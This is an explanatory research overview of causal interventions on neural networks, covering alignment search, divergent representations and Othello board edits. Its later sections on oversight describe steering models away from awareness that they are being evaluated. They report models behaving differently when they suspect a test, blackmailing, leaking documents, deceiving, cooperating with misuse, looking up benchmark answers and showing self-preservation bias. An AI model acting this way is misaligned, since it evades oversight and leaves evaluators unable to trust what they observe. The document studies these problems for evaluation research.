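To study this, researchers first have to know which part of a network holds which variable, and causal abstraction is a framework for testing that. The researcher writes a high-level causal model, which is a small algorithm with named variables, and an alignment that maps each variable to part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

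The usual test is a series of interchange interventions, the swaps from a source run into a base run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. With n possible inputs and one variable V, it is

accuracy = (1/n²) Σ_{b,s} [network's answer on b with V from s = algorithm's answer on b with V from s],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

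The earlier two-unit network, which computes whether two inputs are both true, is small enough that we can test every possible swap. Let the algorithm's variable V be the first input, and align it with the network's first unit. Four bases and four sources give 16 swaps. The algorithm outputs "true" after four of them, when the source's first input and the base's second input are both true. The network's output matches the algorithm's on 15 of the 16 swaps, an accuracy of 94%, even though the unit holds a mixture of both inputs. It fails only on the swap described earlier, from (true, true) into (false, true). A network that always output "false" would score 75%, so 94% is less impressive than it sounds. After the 20-degree rotation, the accuracy is 100%.

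The same swaps can put the network in an unnatural state, one that none of its inputs produces. On its four possible inputs, the network's two units have the values (0, 0), (−0.34, 0.94), (0.94, 0.34) or (0.60, 1.28). Before the rotation, 12 of the 16 swaps produce a pair that isn't on this list, and the network still gives the right answer in 11 of those 12 cases. After the rotation, every swap produces a pair on the list.

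In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. The method of Geiger and colleagues, distributed alignment search, learns it. For a single variable, the edited state is

ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source].

R is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the dimensions assigned to the variable and zeros elsewhere. The formula rotates both states, takes the assigned dimensions from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts R, but not the network's weights, so that the network's answer after each swap matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The learned rotation reached 100% accuracy, while the best groups of individual neurons they found by searching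 reached 60%.

### How edits leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, asked whether edits like these put a network into states that it wouldn't produce on natural inputs, which they call divergent representations. In their simplest proof, a network's natural states fill a disk of radius 1 centered on the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk because its distance from the center is √2, or about 1.41.

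The result holds for most other shapes too. If swapping coordinates never leads outside a region, repeated swaps can produce any combination of the coordinate values found in it, so the region must already contain every combination. Among convex regions, only a box with sides parallel to the axes does. Whenever the value of one coordinate limits the values another can take, some swap leaves the natural range. The proof doesn't establish how many swaps do. If states were spread evenly over the disk, only about 9.5% of random swaps would leave it.

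Grant and colleagues then measured divergence in language models for three methods: adding a difference in means, passing activations through a sparse autoencoder, and swapping with an alignment search. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. With all three methods, the edited states were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. This was true even of the sparse autoencoder, which is meant only to reproduce the activations it receives.

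Divergence can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and an edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output doesn't change. An edit that makes a variable unusually large or small for its context is also harmless if later layers use only the variable's sign.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an edit. Their example has a state h of four numbers, which feed three units:

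u1 = max(0, 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network outputs "A" if its units add up to more than zero and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a B state should turn it into an A state.

| State | h | u1 | u2 | u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
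| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Edited B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Edited B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits work, but the first works only through u3, which no natural state activates. Grant and colleagues find that the effect disappears if the edited state is moved to the nearest mixture of natural A states, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused it. The check is less decisive than it looks, because it moves both edited states to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and so also cancels the second edit, which used only a unit that natural A states activate. That point is exactly halfway between the two natural A states, yet the network classifies it as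 B, so a mixture of natural states can itself be unnatural.

In this example, the edit produces the intended answer through the wrong mechanism, which misleads a researcher but does not harm the output. In a second example, which comes closer to harm, Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value that favors it. With their weights, the network switches to C once the context value passes 0.75 after the case 1 edit, but only above 1.25 without it. Because u3 also feeds the score for C, an edit that seems safe in one context can cause a new error in another.

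### Keeping edits close to natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a counterfactual latent loss to the alignment search. For each swap, they collect natural states that already have the variable values the edited state is supposed to have, and average them to get a target, h_CL. The loss is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL),

which is low when the edited state is close to the target and points in the same direction. On the Alpaca language model, a small weight on this loss brought the edited states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy.

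A version of the new loss that applies only to the dimensions holding the variables was also tested, using a small classifier with artificial data. The distance between edited and natural states was 0.032 when the alignment was trained on the network's answers and 0.007 when it was trained on the new loss. Interchange accuracy was above 99% either way, but the new loss did better when an alignment was moved to a new set of classes. Over 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the distance.

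The method averages natural examples of the combination it aims for, so it can't be used when there are none. A partial correction may create a combination with no natural examples, such as a correct crown color and a mistaken throat color in a model whose two scores always agree.

An edit's distance from natural states is also a poor guide to whether it is pernicious. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which edits depended on them. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. Among edits that produced the intended answer on a pronoun task, those that worked through a planted pathway tended to be slightly closer to natural states than the others, by the two simplest measures of distance. A developer who rejected only the edits farthest from natural states would have kept many that worked through a planted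 pathway.

### Swaps on inputs the model gets wrong

Most interchange experiments use inputs that the model handles correctly. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It asked Alpaca whether a price fell between two limits, and the model was right 85% of the time. Alpaca appeared to use two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the price was above the lower limit and one for whether it was below the upper limit. Swapping these variables gave an interchange accuracy of up to 86%, compared with roughly 50% for a random rotation.

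Wu and colleagues then repeated the test on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong. The best accuracy fell to 71%, but swaps worked at much the same layers and word positions as before, with a correlation of 0.84. They conclude that the model uses the same mechanism on these inputs and may only narrowly miss the right answer.

The swaps copied a variable's value from another input, whether or not that value was true of the original one, so the 71% isn't a success rate for repairs. Suppose a price lies within the limits but Alpaca answers "no". If the swap brings in "below the lower limit", the algorithm's answer also becomes "no", so Alpaca's repeated mistake counts as a success. Wu and colleagues didn't report these cases separately from those where the model had to change its answer.

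Some swaps may have repaired errors. When only the lower-limit variable was swapped, interchange accuracy reached 90%, above the model's own accuracy of 85%, and Wu and colleagues note that a swap can occasionally put the model in a better state. A direct test would take each input the model gets wrong, copy in the *true* value of one variable from an input the model handles well, then do the same with both variables, and count the right answers each time.

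### Editing one square of a board

Board games offer a cleaner test, because the rules determine the right output for any position, even one that no legal game could reach. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players trap lines of their opponent's discs to change their color. The model saw only lists of moves and learned to predict legal ones with an error rate of 0.01%. Probes could still read the contents of each square from its activations. Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that linear probes work if they label discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

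To change one square, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as the new color. A single edit was often not enough. In one example, they changed a disc at the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back because it used information from earlier moves that still implied the old color. Repeating the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last worked best. This is an example of the first explanation, since the unedited values counteracted the edit.

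Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to positions reachable in legal play and 1,000 that led to impossible ones. They compared the model's list of moves with the legal moves on the edited board and counted those it wrongly included or left out. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 for impossible ones. Each edit changed one square and left the others consistent with the new board, so nothing relevant in the model's internal state was still wrong. Any damage had to come from that state being unfamiliar, and there was almost none.

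Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found that this depends on the game. They trained models of the same size on simpler variants, in which a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own color. One variant keeps the color changes and another drops them. One of their methods learns to produce the model's activations from a description of the board, then overwrites the activations at one layer. In standard Othello, a single well-placed overwrite was enough. The table shows the method's results when they swapped the colors of two discs. The first score runs from −1, where the predictions on affected squares match the old board, to +1, where they match the new one. The second, in parentheses, is the share of the overall prediction error that the edit removes.

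| Game | Reachable board | Impossible board |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.78 (0.71) | 0.76 (0.69) |
| Adjacent placement, colors change | 0.71 (0.56) | 0.64 (0.54) |
| Adjacent placement, colors fixed | 0.88 (0.78) | 0.65 (0.08) |

The last row is the best evidence here that an unnatural combination can do damage by itself. On impossible boards, the edit mostly had the intended effect on the affected squares but disturbed the rest of the prediction so much that there was little overall benefit.

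In the same variant, changing the color of a single disc produces a board that no game can reach. The general method failed on these edits, scoring −0.03. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the method to one move of the game, the score rose to 0.86, so the model could handle the impossible board when it received suitable activations. An unnatural combination of *beliefs* is different from an unnatural pattern of *activations*, and here the activations seem to have caused the failure.

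### Two objections to alignment searches

All of this assumes that the researcher has found the right variable, and two results cast doubt on that. As Grant and colleagues explain, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a swap can work by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with one that could affect it but normally never varies. Suppose a state has two parts, (a, d), where a tracks the variable but is ignored by later layers, and d can affect the output but is normally zero. Swapping along the diagonal direction from a source at (1, 0) into a base at (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because d is no longer zero, but the researcher wrongly concludes that the model was using a.

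The usual reply is that this rarely happens, but researchers have disputed that, and Liu and Chen provide some evidence on both sides. When they planted pathways visible in individual neurons, between 81% and 100% of successful swaps on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways, so an alignment search readily uses them where they exist. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons acting outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task, though only in a search that deliberately excluded the most natural directions. These checks can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

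The other objection comes from Sutter and colleagues (2025), who showed, according to Liu and Chen's summary, that a flexible enough alignment can match any network to any algorithm. If so, we could learn nothing about a network from interchange accuracy. A partial reply is to allow only rotations and to test them on an untrained network for comparison. When Wu and colleagues searched for alignments in a randomly initialized language model, accuracy never rose much above that of always guessing the same answer, and it fell to zero when they changed the instructions or inputs. Alpaca's alignments remained almost as accurate after the same changes. However, Geiger and colleagues found that in very wide random networks, even a rotation can create a match to some extent.

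If an alignment is wrong in either way, a harmful "correction" may not have set the intended variable. Researchers should rule this out before attributing the harm to the remaining errors or to an unnatural state.

### Telling the two explanations apart

One test compares each correction with an edit that moves the same variable equally far in the wrong direction and leaves the model in an equally unusual state. If the unusual state causes the damage, both edits should do about the same harm. But they can also do the same harm when the readout is behaving exactly as usual. In the earlier arthritis example, a spur score that is one too high cancels a narrowing score that is one too low. Correcting the spur score makes the grade one too low, and raising it by one instead makes the grade one too high, so the loss is the same. It is more informative to check whether the output moved in the direction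 and by the amount that the readout's ordinary behavior predicts.

Researchers already use similar controls for other purposes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports edits at two neighboring positions in a model's text. The edits disturbed the activations by similar amounts but had very different effects on the confidence the model expressed, so general disruption couldn't explain the result. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the scores of concepts present in each image, then repeated the edits with the concept labels shuffled, keeping the number of edits per image the same, and found that the benefit depended on editing the right concepts.

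It would also help to make the same correction while keeping the model's activations natural. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that moves activations along the curved surface where natural ones lie, instead of straight through the space around it. If a correction still makes behavior worse when the activations stay on that surface, the remaining errors are more likely the cause. For a concept model, a researcher could look for photographs on which the model makes the same partial mistake without any edit, and compare the losses.

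Othello could separate the explanations most directly. Suppose square e is empty and the three squares between it and the edge are f, g and h. The model has mistakenly swapped the colors of the discs on g and h, and the player can trap discs only along this row.

| Board | f | g | h | Is a move at e legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True board | opponent's | opponent's | player's | Yes |
| Model's mistaken board | opponent's | player's | opponent's | Yes |
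| After correcting g | opponent's | opponent's | opponent's | No |

The errors on g and h cancel, so correcting only g should make the model omit a legal move. If the remaining error on h causes the omission, the model's list of moves should exactly match the legal moves on the half-corrected board. If the unnatural state causes it, the list should match the legal moves on neither that board nor the true one. A researcher could run the test on half-corrected boards that legal play can reach and on others that it can't. The low error on impossible boards in the 2022 experiments suggests that, in standard Othello at least, the disc that is still wrong would cause most of the harm.

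No rulebook gives the right output for a language model in a half-corrected state, but Liu and Chen's method for detecting hidden pathways may offer a substitute. The method reruns an edit while keeping each later neuron within its range on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. Liu and Chen used it on successful edits, but researchers could also apply it to harmful corrections. If the damage disappeared, unusual activity in those neurons would be the likely cause. If it persisted, the cause could be either the errors left uncorrected or an unusual combination of individually normal neuron values, which the method often misses.

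## What follows for oversight that edits internal states?

People edit a model's internal state for different reasons. A radiologist wants a better diagnosis, a safety evaluator wants to learn how the model would behave if it held a different belief, and a developer wants to change how a deployed model treats its users. An edit that is good enough for one purpose may be useless or dangerous for another.

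### Three uses and their harms

An expert who corrects a concept knows its true value for that case and sees the new prediction. The harm that matters is a rise in loss on the cases the expert corrects. It should be reported with the useful gain, because the audit by Lai and colleagues showed that a model can look safe on harm alone by ignoring corrections.

When an evaluator edits a belief to see what the model does and discards the output, worse behavior does no harm and may be what the evaluator is looking for. The danger is that the evaluator draws a wrong conclusion about the unedited model. The edit might cause misbehavior that the model would never show without it, or fail to bring out misbehavior that the model would show on its own.

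A developer who edits a deployed model has the least room for error, because real users act on the outputs and nobody checks most of them. The harm includes side effects on requests that the developer never considered. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic announced that it would sometimes alter requests to its Claude models and steer the models without telling users. The 's policy covered a narrow set of cases and was meant to avoid helping with the development of frontier AI models. After strong objections, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours, and it now visibly switches such requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Users who receive a worse answer because of hidden steering can't tell it from an ordinary mistake, so the developer is less likely to hear about side effects.

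### Hiding a test from the model

The main example of evaluators editing internal states is suppressing evaluation awareness, a model's representation, spoken or not, that it is in a test. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, its good behavior is weak evidence about what it will do with real users. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports finding such a representation with linear probes in several open reasoning models and steering it in both directions. The steering changed how safely the models behaved, but the effect differed from model to model.

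Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested is the reverse of a correction, because the evaluator replaces an accurate representation with a false one. But the problem of partial editing remains, because the prompt still contains whatever contrived details revealed the test, and other parts of the model's state may still reflect them.

Anthropic used this kind of steering before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2026) recounts that the model gave no misaligned responses in the company's safety tests, but over 80% of the time its reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Anthropic's system card (the report published with a new model) describes several steering vectors. Some came from features that a sparse autoencoder had linked to testing, and others from contrasting sentences, such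 as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. Steering made the model mention tests less often. It sometimes increased misaligned behavior, but different vectors gave contradictory results.

With Claude Opus 4.5, released soon afterwards, steering again made the model talk about tests less but had little effect on misaligned behavior. The difference may come from training. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on prompts that resembled the safety tests, whereas Opus 4.5 was trained on conversations where the user's problem had a convenient but unethical solution. Opus 4.5's good behavior may therefore have depended less on noticing that it was being tested. The steering may also have been too weak, since the model still sometimes mentioned tests and Anthropic steered only its middle layer.

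In early 2026, Anthropic reported that steering Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions. Its other tests showed limited effects. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage from a Claude system card, apparently the one for Opus 4.6, that attributes most of the change to a single vector contrasting testing with conversation. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. Even with the most effective vector, the model misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4.5 did without steering.

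Anthropic also looked for unspoken awareness in runs of a test that gives the model a chance to commit blackmail, using an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Ivanov quotes the finding that the unsteered model had very high rates of unspoken awareness. Steering did little to reduce them, though the exact effect depends on how one counts runs where awareness changed from spoken to unspoken.

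A separate method supports the finding that Opus 4.6 often recognized tests silently. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

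A drop in how often a model mentions tests is poor evidence that the edit has worked. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports a similar split between what models said about their willingness to take risks and the risks they took. Different steering directions changed the self-reports and the behavior. The behavior vectors kept at least 92% of their effect on behavior after everything they shared with the self-report vectors was removed.

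Mentioning a test may also affect what a model does next. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits the usual test-versus-deployment direction into one part for recognizing the situation and another for choosing an action. Steering a specially trained model toward recognition made it behave more as it did in tests, without a matching increase in how often it mentioned one. When the model did mention a test, doing so reinforced the change in its behavior. Steering could therefore change behavior by removing the mention while leaving the recognition in place.

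### Two readings of the Opus 4.6 result

Suppose steering makes a model cooperate with misuse more often. Evaluators worry that the edit has revealed how the model behaves in deployment, where it wouldn't suspect a test. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also raised the possibility that the model recognizes misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. A request to help a "security team" break into a hospital's computers might look staged whether an evaluator or a criminal wrote it. Suppressing the model's suspicion that a request is staged would then remove a defense it still has in deployment.

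The readings lead to different predictions about real requests. In an example with invented numbers, the model cooperates with 5% of misuse attempts in tests and 15% after the edit.

| Reading | Test, unedited | Test, edited | Real attempt, unedited | Real attempt, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit reveals deployment behavior | 5% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| The edit removes a defense against misuse | 5% | 15% | 5% | 15% |

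A developer with records of real misuse attempts could check the last two columns. The most informative figure is the unedited rate on real attempts, and measuring it requires no steering. A result between 5% and 15% would suggest that both readings are partly right. The method works only for misuse common enough to appear in the records, so it can't show whether a model would commit blackmail. The evaluator should use the model's original responses where possible, because a replayed conversation might look like a test.

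The awareness direction may also be tied to other traits. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy features raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with scheming features. Models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic also seemed better at noticing signs of a test. Suppressing awareness may not make a model less sycophantic, since side effects between two behaviors often differ depending on which one is steered. But an evaluator who sees behavior change after suppressing awareness should check whether sycophancy fell too.

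### When the deployed behavior is known

Hua and colleagues built a model whose deployment behavior they already knew, so that they could test whether steering can reveal it. They trained the model further on documents stating that it writes Python type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code uses) in evaluations but not in deployment. Other documents taught it to recognize a cue that it was being evaluated. A second stage of training strengthened the type-hint habit.

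The researchers then gave the model prompts containing the cue and steered it away from evaluation awareness. It acted as though it were deployed and wrote fewer type hints. They had taken the steering vector from the original model, before this training, using only 16 pairs of prompts, so it couldn't have picked up the type-hint habit directly. The new behavior must have become connected to something the original model already represented about testing.

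This is the best case for the method, because the evaluator's conclusion can be compared with the right answer. But it doesn't show whether suppressing awareness weakens a model's defenses against misuse. Type hints have nothing to do with spotting malicious requests, so this model had no such defense to lose. A harder experiment would train a model to refuse certain harmful requests in both tests and deployment, partly because they look staged, and to behave differently in deployment on some other task. A good edit would change the model's behavior on the other task without weakening its refusals.

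*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the approach of Hua and colleagues to a model without planted behavior, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Suppressing awareness barely changed the model's measured bias toward self-preservation, while steering it to be more aware lowered the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. The paper takes the first result as a sign that awareness wasn't hiding a stronger bias. But only 0.8% of the unsteered responses contained words that indicated awareness, so there may have been very little to suppress. The second result shows that more awareness could make this model look safer, if the steering changed only awareness.

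### The bookshelf control

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a reason to doubt that last condition. Its Model Transparency Team used the blackmail test to repeat Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, an open-weight model. Smith summarizes the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article. The team steered every layer at once and checked that the model could still do mathematics and call software tools. It compared vectors meant to suppress evaluation awareness with control vectors made from sentences unrelated to testing.

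One control vector, built from a pair of sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, affected blackmail about as much as the vector from Hua and colleagues. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered toward the bottom shelf. When steered toward the top shelf, it didn't, and it often stated that it was in an evaluation. The effects also didn't grow steadily with steering strength. Some vectors reduced how often the model mentioned a test and also reduced misbehavior among the runs where it didn't mention one.

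The team still thought that Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting real changes in behavior during tests, but wanted more evidence before relying on them. That seems fair. The awareness vectors may still work for the right reason, but the bookshelf result means that a large effect on blackmail isn't enough to show that they do.

The smaller effects Anthropic found with random controls don't fully answer this. A random direction mostly disturbs parts of the activation that later layers hardly use, while the difference between two real sentences lies in directions the model uses to process text. In the forecasting study by Ong and colleagues, random directions had almost no side effects, while real steering vectors had many. A vector about bookshelves is a tougher comparison, and an evaluator needs many such vectors.

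If an awareness vector were no different from the m controls, it would be equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so its chance of having the largest effect would be 1/(m + 1). That chance is 1/20 with 19 controls but 1/2 with only one, so beating a single control could easily be luck.

### Steering toward an automated grader

A related experiment changed a model's representation of who would judge its work. Researchers gave 270 pairs of prompts to Qwen3.6-27B. In each pair, one prompt stated that a script would check the answer, and the other stated that a person would evaluate it. The researchers used the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of prompt as a steering vector during later tasks.

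Pushing the model toward the automated grader made it more likely to let an executive die in a fictional workplace scenario and to leak company documents. It also made the model choose more answers it recognized as false on TruthfulQA, sometimes reasoning that a trivia test rewards common misconceptions. Pushing it toward the human grader generally had the opposite effect. Steering in either direction did not significantly change how many coding tasks the model solved. However, the model looked up the project's later history, which contained the answers, in 6 of 100 tasks when steered toward the human grader, 11 without steering, and 15 when steered toward the automated grader.

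The original prompts changed both the grader and the criterion. The script checked whether the answer was correct, while the person rated its overall quality. In a smaller follow-up, another researcher separated these two differences by removing from each direction the part it shared with the other. Each cell of the table first gives the figure for a push toward the human side, then the figure for an equal push toward the automated side. The random vector has the same length as the original, and the choice of which side to call human is arbitrary.

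| Vector | Lets the executive die | Leaks documents | Right answers on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14%, 84% | 34%, 92% | 88.1%, 79.6% |
| Who grades | 32%, 74% | 82%, 90% | 87.6%, 83.2% |
| What the grader rewards | 22%, 92% | 38%, 92% | 86.3%, 82.5% |
| Random | 54%, 36% | 94%, 48% | 85.3%, 85.7% |

Much of the original effect on leaking came from what the grader rewarded, and little from who did the grading. An evaluator who knew only the vector's name, "automated grader", would have wrongly attributed the effect to the grader being automated.

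The random vector barely moved the TruthfulQA score but changed the leaking rate by 46 percentage points, nearly as much as the original vector's 58. In dramatic scenarios like blackmail and leaking, a model may be so close to choosing differently that almost any intervention can change its choice. The follow-up used only one random vector, so this result needs repeating, but a control that looks neutral on a question-answering test might not be neutral on a test of behavior.

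The experiment also shows that a model's beliefs about a test have several parts, including whether someone is judging it, who the judge is, what the judge rewards and whether anyone could get hurt. Suppressing only the first may leave a model that no longer represents a test but still tries to earn a high score, a combination that might never occur in deployment. Similarly, early results in the GLM-5 study suggested that changing what the model believed the test was for could work at least as well as making it stop representing a test.

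### Anthropic's practice later in 2026

Suppressing awareness became a regular part of Anthropic's system cards during 2026. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on measuring unspoken awareness and on inhibiting it. Steering slightly worsened that model's behavior. Steering increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use. The company described the effects on behavior so far as modest. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5, also from June, reported substantial awareness of being tested, which the model didn't always put into words, as Anthropic had found with Opus 4.8. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation of its risk assessment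 that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a more detailed measurement. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each test transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But the card gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behavior, or even whether it made it better or worse.

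That criticism seems right. A judge who links a readout to a choice is interpreting one run. Measuring the effect requires a second run in which the awareness is different and everything else is as similar as possible. Steering was one way to attempt this, and the comparison is still necessary despite steering's problems with controls.

Selecting transcripts in which the model never mentions a test is a weaker substitute. Anthropic chose the main case studies this way for an audit published on its Alignment Science Blog, and acknowledged that the method falls far short of ruling out subtler kinds of awareness.

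### Checks for an edit

An evaluator should first compare the edit with giving the model the information in its prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that produces a marker in situations it treats as evaluations. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero on every dataset. The best steering vectors reduced it less. Wording can matter as much for prompts as for vectors. For example, stating that the model was deployed had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

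Prompts can also provide the effect estimate missing from the Mythos 5.2 card, at least for one environment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a coding test stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, but its direction is clear, and the edit was one true sentence that anyone can read. Making a model believe it is not being tested is harder, because a prompt that says so may look suspicious. The model may also treat the denial as a supposition, as with the shallow beliefs that Slocum and colleagues induced by prompting. Agreement between prompting and steering is better evidence than either result alone, because the two methods are unlikely to have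 the same side effects.

Single edits and sets of edits both need testing. Verghese and colleagues found models that responded well to full correction but did worse under partial correction, so the result for a set of edits doesn't carry over to its members. Results for single edits don't carry over to the set either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed two steering vectors that each steered a model toward its own task, but together steered it toward an unrelated one. He also constructed one vector that produced four different tasks at four different strengths. Those vectors came from a deliberate search, so ordinary ones may behave better, but an evaluator can't assume they will. For evaluation awareness, a reasonable minimum would be to edit three beliefs separately and in every combination: whether the situation is a test, who is judging,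 and what they want to find out. That makes seven edits, each tested at more than one strength, plus an unedited baseline.

Control edits should match the real edit in size and in number of places edited, and they should be run on the same test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) shows why using the same test matters. On tasks with eight cues that suggested a test, replacing the activity of 1,000 selected neurons in QwQ-32B with average values lowered its evaluation awareness from 18.7% to 2.7%, and replacing 30,000 lowered it to 0.3%. The researchers compared the selected neurons with random ones when they measured general ability, but not in this experiment. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the 30,000 neurons were specific to awareness, because disturbing so many neurons might make a model less likely to comment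 on its situation at all.

Using control vectors of the same length as the real edit is a start, but two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. It would be better to include some controls that change the model's predictions on ordinary text about as much as the real edit does.

Evaluators should also report the rates before and after the edit, not just the change. A rise in misbehavior from 0% to 8% is a different finding from a rise from 40% to 48%. If an edit is meant to fix something, the report should separate the cases it fixed from those it broke. It should also include cases where the model had nothing to fix, which the triage study of missed medical hazards left out of its counts. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden backdoors (harmful behaviors that a secret trigger sets off) in 16 small models. A direction from a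 probe did no better than random ones. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks could miss damage that steering did to the models' written answers, so an unchanged benchmark score doesn't show that a steered model still writes normally.

Finally, the evaluator should check related beliefs after the edit. For evaluation awareness, this means looking for unspoken awareness with a method that wasn't used to build the vector, as Anthropic did with the activation oracle. If the evaluator tests the edit with the same readout that guided it, a good result may mean only that the edit changed what that readout detects. The evaluator should also check whether the model still represents a harmful request as harmful. If that representation weakens along with its representation of being tested, the second reading of the Opus 4.6 result becomes more likely.

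Such checks may often give mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open-weight models all represented the difference between tests and other situations in a form a linear probe could read, but that linear edits only partly controlled it.

### Imperfect edits as evidence

Steering can still be useful to an evaluator when the edit is imperfect, if the evaluator knows roughly how often the edit gives misleading results. Doctors likewise use medical tests that have false positives.

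Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in deployment. Let a be the probability that the edited model misbehaves in the test if it would also do so in deployment, and b the probability that it misbehaves in the test if it would not. After seeing the edited model misbehave, the chance that the problem is real is

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b).

The table uses invented values for a and b.

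| a | b | If the edited model misbehaves | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 14% | 9% |

In the first row, the edit is far from perfect but clearly useful. In the second, it causes misbehavior just as often in a safe model as in an unsafe one, so the evaluator learns nothing. The bookshelf vector suggests this could happen. In the third row, the edit often fails to suppress awareness, so an unsafe model continues to behave well and the estimate stays close to 10% whatever the result.

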